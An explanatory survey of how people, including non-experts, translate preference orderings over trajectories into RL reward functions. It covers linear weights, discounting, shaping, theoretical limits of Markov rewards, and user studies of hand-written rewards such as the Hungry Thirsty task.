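# How people without reinforcement learning expertise turn a preference ordering into a reward function

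## What does it mean for a reward function to match a preference ordering?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns how to act from numerical feedback. The agent acts in a setting such as a board game or a simulated road, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The method has produced programs that play Go, race cars and control the cooling of data centres.

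Somebody has to write the reward function, the rule that produces the numbers, and it is the designer's main means of telling the agent what to do. People can usually tell which of two outcomes is better, and can often rank a handful from better to worse, well before they could decide how many points each one deserves. Such a ranking is called a preference ordering. Reward design means turning what a person wants into a function that an agent can learn from. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, give the example of a racing agent that should win while showing good sportsmanship. Most people understand that instruction and would recognise a driver who followed it, but turning it into a formula is hard.

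### Rewards, returns and discounts

Suppose a self-driving car carries a passenger across town and, for simplicity, makes one decision a minute. The car's software is the agent. Each minute, it registers its situation (position, speed, traffic), picks an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. One complete trip is a trajectory, and the total reward over the trip is the return.

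The passenger ranks whole trips, but the reward function assigns a reward each minute. Only the return, which is the total reward over a trip, can be compared with the passenger's ranking. The same policy can, by chance, produce a quick trip one day and a slow one the next. Learning algorithms therefore aim for the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trips a policy might produce, weighted by their probability.

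Many designers also make later rewards count for less. They choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply each reward by γ once for every step that passes before it arrives:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here G is the return and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in order. With γ = 1 there is no discounting. Even a value just below 1 can discount heavily if the agent acts often. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, Knox calculates in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, that γ = 0.99 reduces a reward's value by 90% within 23 seconds and 99% within 46. A collision one minute ahead would hardly count. Discounting can also change which behaviour is best. If one option gives 1 point now and another gives 2 points a step later, any γ below 0.5 makes the first option better. So a reward function can match someone's ordering under one discount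 and fail to match it under another. Knox recommends no discount for tasks with a natural end, partly because people do not seem to judge outcomes this way, and the car trip example below uses no discount.

### The linear reward

The simplest useful reward function is linear. The designer picks a few measurable quantities, called features, multiplies each by a number, called its weight, and adds up the results. Since the return is a sum over steps, all that matters about a trip is the total of each feature:

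G = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the feature totals for the whole trip and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, take advantage of this and describe a trajectory by its feature totals alone, with no list of what happened when. That is convenient for the person who has to do the comparing, who now faces two short rows of numbers. It also means that anything left out of the features has no effect on the return whatsoever.

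A linear reward function subtracts the same amount for every extra minute, which is wrong for a passenger who will miss a train at minute 31. The usual fix is to add a feature, in this case one that records whether the passenger caught the train. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend the linear form for roughly these reasons: the complications can go into the features, the weights stay readable, and their own method for finding weights only makes sense if the reward is linear. Knox advises designers to start with a linear reward and "stubbornly try to make it work".

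### Three trips across town

Suppose the car has three possible trips, A, B and C, and the passenger ranks A over B and B over C. All the features here are undesirable, so the return is minus their weighted sum, and the trip with the lowest sum has the highest return.

| Trip | Minutes | Dollars | Hard brakes | Total with weights 1, 1, 1 | Total with weights 1, 2, 3 | Total with weights 1, 1.5, 2 |
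|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 1 | 41 | 53 | 47 |
| B | 25 | 14 | 1 | 40 | 56 | 48 |
| C | 22 | 10 | 6 | 38 | 60 | 49 |

Equal weights reverse the ranking, so a car trained on them would choose C, the trip the passenger likes least. Weights are exchange rates between different units, so weights of 1, 1 and 1 value a minute at exactly a dollar, even though they look like a fair way to treat three concerns. The passenger has already rejected that rate by choosing A over B, which would save five minutes for four dollars.

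With weights of 1, 2 and 3 the totals come to 53, 56 and 60, and the returns now fall in the passenger's order. This is what Shi and Knox mean by a human-aligned reward function, namely one that adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, spell out how a reward function produces an ordering in the first place. Among trajectories that begin in the same state, one ranks at least as high as another exactly when its return is at least as large. The reward function is human-aligned if that ordering and the person's are the same. (Agreement can also be partial, and the same paper proposes a score for it, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.)

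Whether a reward function is aligned depends on whose preferences it is meant to match. The equal weights would be perfectly aligned for a passenger in a hurry who ranks C first, then B, then A.

The reward function must also match the whole ordering, not just the top choice. Weights of 1, 2 and 2 give A, B and C totals of 52, 55 and 54, which puts A first, as the passenger wants, but wrongly puts C ahead of B. Nobody would notice as long as A was available, but if roadworks closed that route, the car would take C, with its six hard brakes, instead of B.

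### One ordering, many rewards

The weights 1, 1.5 and 2 match the passenger's ordering too, with totals of 47, 48 and 49. So do infinitely many others. Fix the weight of a minute at 1, and write c for the weight of a dollar and b for the weight of a hard brake. Preferring A to B requires 30 + 10c + b to be less than 25 + 14c + b, which simplifies to c > 1.25. Preferring B to C requires b > 0.6 + 0.8c. Any pair of numbers that satisfies both conditions will do. (For some orderings no reward function will do, a separate problem.)

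Part of this freedom is harmless. Doubling all the weights doubles every return but doesn't change the order, so, as Shi and Knox put it, only the direction of the weight vector matters, meaning the ratios between the weights. Changing those ratios can change how trips rank. Suppose a fourth trip, D, takes 20 minutes, costs 14 dollars plus 2 dollars in tolls, and has one hard brake. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, its total is 55, which is worse than A's 53. With weights of 1, 1.5 and 2, its total is 46, which is better than A's 47. Both reward functions agree with everything the passenger has stated so far, but they would lead the car to take different routes.

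Unlike doubling, adding the same amount to every step can change the ordering. Adding a penalty of one point a minute to the weights 1, 2 and 3 changes the totals to 83, 81 and 82, so that B comes first and A last, because the penalty applies more times on a longer trip. According to Knox, such a shift is safe for the choice of the best policy only when, from any given state, all possible trajectories have the same length. Trips to a destination don't meet this condition.

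Matching a preference ordering is harder still when outcomes are uncertain. Knox uses the example of a car that can drive safely to its destination (return 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50), as do Muslimani and colleagues. Those returns are in the right order. But a policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so training would favour it over staying parked, even though most people would leave the car parked. A crash return of −100 keeps the three outcomes in the same order and lowers the risky policy's expected return to −1, below staying parked. Only the order of the returns matters when outcomes are certain, but uncertainty makes the distances between them matter too. This is why Knox reserves the term "perfectly aligned" for a reward function that also ranks gambles as the person does. That standard is much more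 demanding, and a ranking of three certain outcomes isn't enough to show that a reward function meets it.

### Shaping

An agent that gets no useful feedback until the end of a task learns slowly, so designers often add rewards for apparent progress. This is shaping, and it can change the ordering. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows a bicycle that earns 100 points at its goal. A bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction makes riding in circles more rewarding than arriving. The original paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), offers a safe form:

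r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s and s' are the states before and after the step, and Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state, for example a higher one nearer the goal. Moving back cancels the bonus for moving forward. Over a whole trajectory only the potential of the starting state remains, so trajectories with the same start keep their order. (If the task ends and there is no discount, the final state needs a potential of zero.)

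### Who states the preferences and who writes the reward

A non-expert here is someone without training in reinforcement learning, however well they know the task. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, study people without AI expertise in general, while Muslimani and colleagues have in mind domain experts, who know the task thoroughly but typically couldn't write a reward function for it. A diabetes nurse or a traffic planner would count as a non-expert. Practitioners are people who have studied or used reinforcement learning.

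Usually, a domain expert describes preferences, constraints and desired outcomes, and a reinforcement learning practitioner turns the description into a reward function. Sony's GT Sophy, an agent that outraced top human players of the video game Gran Turismo, is one example. According to Ma and colleagues, reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined its reward function together over time.

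Neither the passenger nor the engineer can easily check that the reward function matches the passenger's preferences. The passenger asks for a quick, cheap and comfortable trip, and the engineer writes down three features with equal weights. The passenger can't see that these weights favour trip C, and the engineer can't know that this passenger minds five extra hard brakes more than three minutes and four dollars. As a result, both may believe they agree until the car sets off.

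Some preferences are also lost when people explain them to whoever writes the reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a reward for driving might have to include: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Drivers may never mention some of these because they seem too obvious. Pedestrians, residents and regulators also have preferences about the trip, but they aren't part of the conversation.

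There is some direct evidence that practitioners make mistakes when matching a reward function to a preference ordering. Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners a ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, from a small grid game in which an agent must find food and water. The practitioners then compared two reward functions at a time and chose the one that better reflected the ranking. When they had only the ranking and the functions to go on, they picked the function that trained the better agent 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than chance. The sample was small and the game was simple, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the game's own score, so it had none of the gaps or contradictions a real person might introduce, and the practitioners only had to choose a reward function, which should be easier than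 writing one.

Shi and Knox set out a procedure to let people outside the field do more of their own reward design. Knox sketches a similar procedure in a set of slides and warns that there are no established best practices yet. Combined, the two procedures have five steps: defining objectives, choosing features, setting weights, testing and revising.

The passenger starts with objectives, perhaps "avoid traffic" and "avoid tolls", and asks why each one matters until the answers reach things worth wanting for their own sake, such as a short trip and a low cost. The passenger then chooses a measurable feature for each. Comfort can't be measured directly, so the number of hard brakes stands in for it. Comparisons like the one between A and B then narrow down the weights. Next, the passenger checks whether the resulting returns rank trips in the preferred order, preferably including trips like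 D that were not used to set the weights. If they don't, the passenger goes back to whichever step caused the problem. A misplaced D may only require new weights. If the passenger refuses a trip that looks excellent on all three features, say because the route runs past a school at closing time, that points to a missing feature.

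## Can every ordering be written as a reward function?

Some orderings can't be written as a reward function. Although infinitely many weights fit the passenger's ranking of trips A, B and C, some sensible rankings can't be matched by any weights. A ranking of outcomes that are certain can also fail to determine what an agent should do when outcomes are uncertain. Most learning algorithms use rewards that don't depend on what happened earlier, which rules out further orderings.

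### Features that only matter together

Suppose a traveller and their suitcase would go to the airport in separate cars. Let x₁ be 1 if the traveller goes and 0 if not, and let x₂ be the same for the suitcase. The traveller is happy if both go, (1,1), and happy enough if both stay at home, (0,0). Either is better than flying without luggage, (1,0), or sending the luggage alone, (0,1).

With weights w₁ and w₂, the return of (0,0) is 0, that of (1,0) is w₁, that of (0,1) is w₂ and that of (1,1) is w₁ + w₂. Preferring (0,0) to (1,0) requires w₁ to be negative, but preferring (1,1) to (0,1) requires w₁ + w₂ to be greater than w₂, so w₁ would also have to be positive, which is impossible. A quicker proof is that the two good outcomes, (0,0) and (1,1), add up to (1,1), and so do the two bad ones, (1,0) and (0,1). Any linear reward therefore gives both pairs the same combined return, which is impossible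 if each good outcome has a higher return than each bad one.

A third feature, the product x₁x₂, removes the contradiction. It equals 1 only when both go. With weights of −1, −1 and 3, the returns are 0 for (0,0), 1 for (1,1) and −1 for each of the others, as the traveller wants. Shi and Knox leave complications of this kind to the choice of features. The weights become harder to interpret, though. The weight of −1 on x₁ suggests that the traveller dislikes going to the airport, which is true only if the suitcase stays behind.

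Timing is also a problem because the return adds up rewards step by step. If the suitcase leaves at nine and the traveller at ten, no single step contains both events, so the reward at ten has to depend on whether the suitcase left at nine.

### Gambles

In the earlier driving example, a safe arrival had a return of 10 and staying parked had a return of 0. Lowering the crash return from −50 to −200 doesn't change the order of the three outcomes. But it lowers the expected return of the policy that crashes 10% of the time from 4 to −11, which is worse than staying parked. A ranking of the three outcomes is therefore not enough to choose between the two reward functions.

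The missing information is how much risk the person accepts. Knox and colleagues express it as an indifference point, the probability p of success at which the gamble is exactly as good as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

With a crash return of −50, p is 5/6, so the reward function favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. With −200, the limit is one in 21. A limit of one in a million would require a crash return of about −10 million.

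A reward function can order outcomes correctly and still set an unreasonable limit on how often a car may crash. Knox and colleagues could check both the ordering and the limit for nine published reward functions for autonomous driving. Only two ranked a parked car above a crash. Even the stricter of those two would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

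### Rewards that ignore the past

Reinforcement learning relies on the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal and what the reward can be based on. In the standard setting, the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state.

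In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks Markov rewards can express. They imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who learns from the rewards she writes. Alice can state her task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies or a partial ordering of trajectories. They proved that each of these forms includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

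Their main counterexample needs only two states and has the same structure as the suitcase problem. The agent chooses left or right in the first state and again in the second, and Alice wants the two choices to differ. For left-then-right to beat left-then-left, "right" must earn more than "left" in the second state, but for right-then-left to beat right-then-right, it must earn less. No reward based on the current state and action can satisfy both requirements, whatever the discount. A more natural example is telling an agent on a grid to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A reward computed from the current square and the current move can't capture this because it doesn't depend on the previous move.

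These results concern orderings, but if Alice only wants one particular policy to rank first, a suitable reward always exists, at least when that policy picks a definite action in each state. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) construct one by giving +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But whoever writes that reward must already know the right action in every situation, which the agent was supposed to find. The rest of the ordering also matters because, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, training in complex settings often fails to find the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

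Alice can check whether a reward function exists for her task. Abel and colleagues treat the reward for each state and action as an unknown. The return of a trajectory is then a weighted sum of unknowns, and each preference becomes an inequality requiring the better trajectory's return to exceed the worse one's by at least some margin ε. Linear programming, a standard method, finds the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, those rewards match the ordering; otherwise, no rewards do. In the left-right example, let d be how much more "right" earns than "left" in the second state. The inequalities require both γd and −γd to be at least ε, so the largest possible ε is zero, and the test correctly shows that no rewards match the ordering.

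If the rewards can be any numbers, the test runs in polynomial time, so its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For orderings of policies, its inputs also include how often each policy visits each state. Calculating this requires a full model of the environment, which few non-experts could supply.

Abel and colleagues tested how often a set of acceptable policies has no matching reward function. For each setting they tried, they drew 200 random sets in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. So the failures aren't confined to specially built puzzles, but the results are weak evidence of how often a real person would run into the problem, because people don't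 ask for random sets.

### What a person's preferences must satisfy

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved that a Markov reward can express a set of preferences exactly when those preferences meet five conditions. The preferences are between histories (records of what happened) and between gambles over histories. The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

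| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can compare any two options, if only to call them equally good | Having no view on whether a passenger's comfort outweighs a pedestrian's |
| Transitivity | A over B and B over C imply A over C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better | A fixed limit on the overall risk of a crash |
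| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one | Staying parked rather than accepting any chance of a crash, however tiny |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier event may shrink the gap between two continuations by a set factor, but can't reverse it | Wanting right after left, and left after right |

Independence is the least obvious of these conditions. Suppose a passenger wants the fastest service with a crash risk below one in a million. Service 1 takes 40 minutes and has a risk of 0.5 in a million. Service 2 takes 30 minutes and has a risk of 1.5 in a million, so the passenger picks Service 1. Now suppose that, whichever service the passenger picks, half of all trips use a riskless route that takes an hour. The overall risks fall to 0.25 and 0.75 in a million, which are both within the limit, so the passenger switches to Service 2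 because it is faster. A ranking by expected return can't switch like this, because the riskless half adds the same amount to each service's return. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case to show why goals with constraints violate independence.

The theorem allows the discount to vary from step to step. Fewer preferences qualify if the discount is fixed. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh likewise found that a plain sum of rewards can represent preferences only if they meet an extra condition called additivity. Bowling and colleagues show that additivity is the special case of their own condition with no discounting.

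Decades of psychology research have shown that people's choices often violate the rules of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave is separate from how they express their goals. That may be a sound defence of the reward hypothesis, but it helps little when a non-expert's stated preferences are all the designer has to work from.

### Several objectives, and caution

Most people have more than one objective, and Skalse and Abate asked when several can be folded into one reward. They assume that each objective already has a Markov reward of its own, and they require the combined reward to rank all policies correctly, including those that choose at random. Their answer is that a single Markov reward can do this only if the rule for combining the objectives amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, that excludes

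- putting one objective strictly first and using the next only to break ties
- judging a policy by whichever objective it serves worst
- counting how many objectives reach a set threshold
- maximising one objective as long as another stays above a minimum.

"Safety first, then speed" is an example of the first rule. It may seem that a huge weight on crashes would do the job, and for a short list of definite trips it would. Now let a crash count for a million minutes, and compare two policies, one of which is a minute slower but lowers the crash risk by one in ten million. The reduction in risk is worth a tenth of a minute, so the reward favours the faster, riskier policy. A larger weight only moves the point at which this happens. (Plenty of people who say "safety first" would accept that trade, in which case a weighted sum describes their wishes better than their slogan does.)

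Skalse and Abate also studied risk aversion, which economists usually model by applying a function that flattens out, such as a square root, to the value of each outcome. A certain 5 is then worth about 2.24 and an even chance of 11 or nothing about 1.66, so the certain 5 is preferred even though the gamble has the higher average. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward function can't be rewritten to replace every return with its square root when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. If two Markov rewards put every conceivable trajectory in the same order, their returns can differ only in scale and by a constant, and neither difference affects attitudes to risk.

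The theorem is consistent with the driving example, where a crash return of −200 made the car more cautious without changing the order. The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, whereas the example has three trajectories with separate endings, so the designer can give each one any return. Skalse and Abate accept that environments whose paths branch and never rejoin are an exception. They give this exception little weight because the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and the resulting reward would stop working as intended in a different environment.

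### What richer features recover, and what they cost

The usual reply is that the designer should enlarge the state. If the state in the left-right example also records the first choice, each of the four combinations can have its own reward, and the contradiction disappears. Enlarging the state also solves the suitcase problem. It can let the reward express caution too, as an example from Bowling and colleagues shows. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. If the designer dislikes variation in the total strongly enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A Markov reward can produce this behavior only if the state includes the first number.

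According to Bowling and colleagues, a reward function can always represent preferences that meet the first four conditions, provided the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the change in the value of the history so far. More memory can therefore repair any failure of the fifth condition, but not a failure of the first four, because without them no assignment of values to histories matches the preferences. No feature can express the fixed limit on crash risk, because the probability of a crash is a property of the policy, not of a single trip.

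Even where the reply succeeds, it is hard for a non-expert to apply. They have to realise that no weights will fit, which can be a useful sign that a feature is missing, and then work out which one. Ten features form 45 pairs, so adding the product of each pair would raise the number of weights from 10 to 55. In Shi and Knox's method, the number of comparisons a person must answer grows slightly faster than the number of weights, so they would have to answer more than five times as many. Adding all possible products of ten yes-or-no features would give 1,023 weights, enough to match any ranking of the 1,024 possible outcomes, but the person could then just as easily score each outcome directly.

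Memory makes learning harder for the agent too. Twenty yes-or-no events have more than a million possible combined outcomes, and Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

A repaired reward may also work only in the environment it was designed for. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a matching reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that should always be able to return to its starting point. For a known environment, a designer could list every state from which return is possible and penalise the rest. That list would be wrong in a new environment, and a domain expert who said "don't get stuck" would have no reason to expect this.

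The alternative is to state the goal in a form other than a single Markov reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists several more expressive forms, including constraints, strict priorities and temporal logic (a formal language for statements such as "always" and "eventually"). *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives. Some can express everything the others can, but the researchers suspect that none of those is practical to train on in general. They advise learning several and choosing carefully, which is reasonable for practitioners but of little use to a nurse or a traffic planner.

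## How well do people write reward numbers by hand?

If a reward function that matches the preference ordering exists, the most direct way to find its numbers is to write them by hand. Researchers have tested this with practitioners and with people who mostly had no AI training, using tasks small enough for a computer to check every answer. About half of the reward functions in each group failed. Practitioners failed mainly because they scored each situation by how good it looked, without adding up the reward the agent would collect over a whole trajectory.

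### Three robots and a table of scores

Rani and colleagues compared two ways of telling a robot what to do: a reward function, and a goal that lists the facts that should be true when the robot finishes. They expected people to do better with goals, which are closer to the way people give each other instructions.

The study used three simulated tasks. In one, a robot carries a suitcase across a workspace; in another, a robot stacks blocks; in the third, a battery-powered car picks up a passenger, drops them off and recharges. Each task had six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, including one that ended the task. Participants wrote the reward function as a table with one cell for each pair of a fact and an action, between 24 and 35 cells in all. For each action it took, the robot received that action's scores under every fact that was true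 at the time. If the only entry is 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase, the robot's best plan is to pick up the suitcase and end the task.

Fifteen online participants watched videos of the robots and wrote both a goal and a reward table that would produce the same behaviour. Each did this for all three tasks, producing 45 goals and 45 tables. The researchers then calculated the best trajectory under each table and compared it with the video.

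| Result | Goals | Reward tables |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with no unnecessary entries | 2 | 1 |
| Correct, with more entries than necessary | 6 | 16 |
| Correct, but other behaviour would score just as well | 0 | 4 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 24 |

47% of the reward tables were correct, compared with 18% of the goals. The goals failed so often because people described the process instead of the result. After watching a robot pick up a suitcase, carry it and put it down, they would include "the robot is holding the suitcase" in the goal, although this was no longer true at the end. The robot can't meet a goal that requires the suitcase to be both in its grip and on the floor. A reward table with the same mistake can still work, because a few points for holding the suitcase along the way need not stop the robot from delivering it.

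The researchers ran two follow-ups to explain the gap. In one, they added animations to the videos to show when a fact became false. Five participants then got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 reward tables right, so the gap nearly closed. In the other, 15 participants worked only on the suitcase task and scored each fact regardless of the action. They got 10 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 reward functions right. Rani and colleagues conclude that including actions in the table had made rewards easier to write. The figures don't obviously support this, since people did better without actions (67%) than with them (47%), although the mix of tasks was different. A safer conclusion is that people are about as accurate with rewards as with goals once they can see which facts hold at the end, but still get at least a third of the rewards wrong.

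The researchers also expected people to leave things out, but people more often put in too much. In the main study, 16 of the 21 correct reward tables had more entries than they needed. About three quarters of the incorrect goals contained facts that didn't belong, and hardly any were wrong only because something was missing. Rani and colleagues think that too many entries may rule out clever solutions the designer hadn't thought of, while too few may allow behaviour nobody wanted.

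The test of correctness was fairly lenient. A table passed if the behaviour in the video was at least tied for best, so a table full of zeros would pass because it makes every trajectory equally good. Without the four tables that allowed ties, the success rate falls from 47% to 38%. The test also covered only the top of the ordering. Nobody asked the participants how they would rank the remaining trajectories, so the extra entries in the 16 overfilled tables might have matched their preferences or contradicted them.

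Writing rewards also took more time and effort. Participants took an average of 149 seconds per reward table and 82 seconds per goal, and rated the mental demand at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals. Thirteen of the 15 found goals easier to specify. In a small pilot, one person who was struggling with the scores said, "I don't understand, I'm very bad at this". This lack of confidence is a practical problem because people who believe they are bad at writing rewards may hand the task to an engineer, even if they would have written rewards about as well as goals.

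Reading a reward function was much easier than writing one. Another 15 people saw a correct goal or reward table and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, compared with 33% for guessing, and took about the same time on both. It may therefore make more sense to ask non-experts to check rewards than to write them. But checking a real reward function is harder than this task, in which one of the three videos was always correct. If a faulty reward leads to behaviour that nobody has imagined, nobody will have included that behaviour among the options.

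Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The tasks were small enough for people to list every relevant fact, the outcomes involved no chance, and the robots couldn't get stuck in loops. Also, five of the 15 participants who wrote specifications had taken an AI course, and one described themselves as an AI expert.

### Four numbers for a hungry agent

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 practitioners a task that required choosing only four numbers. Seventeen were PhD students, and the others were undergraduates, master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth.

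The task was a game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with some walls, food in one corner and water in another. It has 200 steps to eat as often as possible, and on each step it can move, eat or drink. Eating removes hunger for one step only. The agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The best policy is to drink, walk to the food, eat until thirst returns and then walk back to the water.

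The reward depends on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. That makes four situations, each with its own number:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty]

The numbers [0, 0, 1, 1] describe the task exactly, because they give one point for every step without hunger. Each participant had about an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. They could train as many agents as time allowed and watch them play. A graph showed how often each agent ate. Most designers don't get this much help, since a real task seldom comes with an agreed measure of success. The ten best results earned a $10 bonus.

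The food and water could be in 12 arrangements, and participants had to find one reward function that worked in all of them. Booth and colleagues tested each submission by calculating the best policy under it and counting how often the agent ate. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 (83%) led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 (47%) did when the two were as far apart as possible. The other 16 participants had submitted reward functions that failed in at least some arrangements.

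The share of correct tables in the main study by Rani and colleagues was also 47%, by coincidence. The two studies measured different things, so the matching figures don't mean that novices write rewards as well as practitioners do.

| | Rani and colleagues | Booth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 people online, two thirds with no AI course | 30 practitioners |
| What they wrote | Tables of 24 to 35 scores | Four numbers, an algorithm and its settings |
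| What they had to go on | A video of the behaviour to reproduce | A written aim and the results of their own training runs |
| Role of chance | None | Thirst returned at random |
| What counted as success | The behaviour in the video was among the best | The best policy ate as often as possible in all 12 layouts |
| What the 47% refers to | Reward tables | People |

### Scoring states instead of trajectories

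Most of the practitioners judged how good it was to be in each of the four situations, then gave the best one the highest number, the worst one the lowest, and the other two numbers in between. Booth and colleagues heard this kind of reasoning from 83% of the participants as they worked. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent visits each situation.

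Participant P25 reasoned that it was best to be fed and not thirsty, worst to be hungry and thirsty, and better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. P25's reward function gave -1.0 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, -0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and 1.0 for being fed and not thirsty. This ranking is sensible, but an agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on every step, or about 60 points over the whole game, without ever eating.

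To see why drinking beats looking for food, suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. On a lucky trip, the agent walks nine steps without getting thirsty, eats ten times (about the average before thirst returns), becomes thirsty and walks nine steps back, for a total of 28 steps. The table compares this trip with 28 steps of drinking and shows what changes if P25's 0.3 becomes −0.3.

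| | Stay and drink | Walk, eat and return |
|---|---|---|
| Steps hungry but not thirsty | 28 | 9 |
| Steps fed and not thirsty | 0 | 10 |
| Steps hungry and thirsty | 0 | 9 |
| Return with [-1.0, 0.3, -0.35, 1.0] | 8.4 | 3.7 |
| Return with [-1.0, -0.3, -0.35, 1.0] | −8.4 | −1.7 |

Both reward functions rank the four situations in the same order but rank the two trajectories in opposite orders. A person can therefore rank every pair of situations correctly and still write a reward function that trains the wrong behaviour.

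The gaps between the numbers explain the difference. With P25's original numbers, each step spent eating earns 0.7 more than a step spent drinking, but each thirsty step on the way back earns 1.3 less. Ten meals gain 7 points, and nine thirsty steps lose 11.7. With −0.3, the meals gain 13 points and the walk back loses only 6.3. To choose these numbers well, a designer has to think about how long the agent will spend in each situation, which depends on the distance to the food and how quickly thirst returns. Deciding whether thirst is worse than hunger doesn't raise these questions.

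It also explains how a reward function can work in one layout and fail in another. Participant P23 submitted [-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which worked with food and water in neighbouring corners but not in opposite ones. With these numbers, a meal earns 0.5 more than a step of drinking, and a thirsty step earns 0.55 less. If the food is three steps away, ten meals gain 5 points and the walk back loses 1.65, so the trip is worthwhile. If it is nine steps away, the walk back loses 4.95, so the trip gains almost nothing even if the agent reaches the food without becoming thirsty. The chance of that is only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so on average the agent does better by staying at the water.

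While working, P23 remarked that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water" than look for food. P23 still submitted a function that gave 0.5 points a step for that state.

Non-experts seem to think about rewards in a similar way. Booth and colleagues cite Knox and the computer scientist Peter Stone, who found in 2015 that non-experts training an agent with live feedback also judged its behaviour moment by moment and largely ignored how rewards accumulate. Rani and colleagues' robot tasks couldn't reveal the most damaging form of this mistake because the robots had no way to collect points forever.

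It was natural for the practitioners to score situations one at a time, because the interface gave them four boxes, one for each situation. Seeing a box for "hungry but not thirsty" naturally leads people to think about how good that situation is. It would be more useful to ask whether an agent that drinks for 200 steps has done better or worse than one that eats 60 times and is often thirsty. Anyone who understands the game can answer that, even without training in reinforcement learning.

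### Unnecessary shaping and overfitting

Every participant could have chosen the reward function [0, 0, 1, 1], and all the algorithms on offer could learn from it, but 97% used shaping, for example by adding points for not being thirsty or a penalty for being hungry. People also use shaping in tasks other than Hungry Thirsty. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), which tested a tool that helps people tune weights, 10 of 11 participants gave a simulated lunar lander frequent rewards instead of rewarding only the outcome.

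Nearly all the practitioners worked by trial and error. They tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each, and only two people kept their first one. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had refined their most recent reward function by trial and error. Eighteen had judged it by watching the trained agent, and only two had scored example trajectories. Practitioners evidently did not often compare returns with a preference ordering, which is the most direct test of whether a reward function is human-aligned.

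Trial and error can also leave a designer with reward numbers that suit one particular algorithm and its settings, because the designer keeps changing the numbers until that agent performs well. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its own data closely but predicts new data badly. A reward function is overfitted if it outperforms some alternative in the setup where the designer tried it but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of setups.

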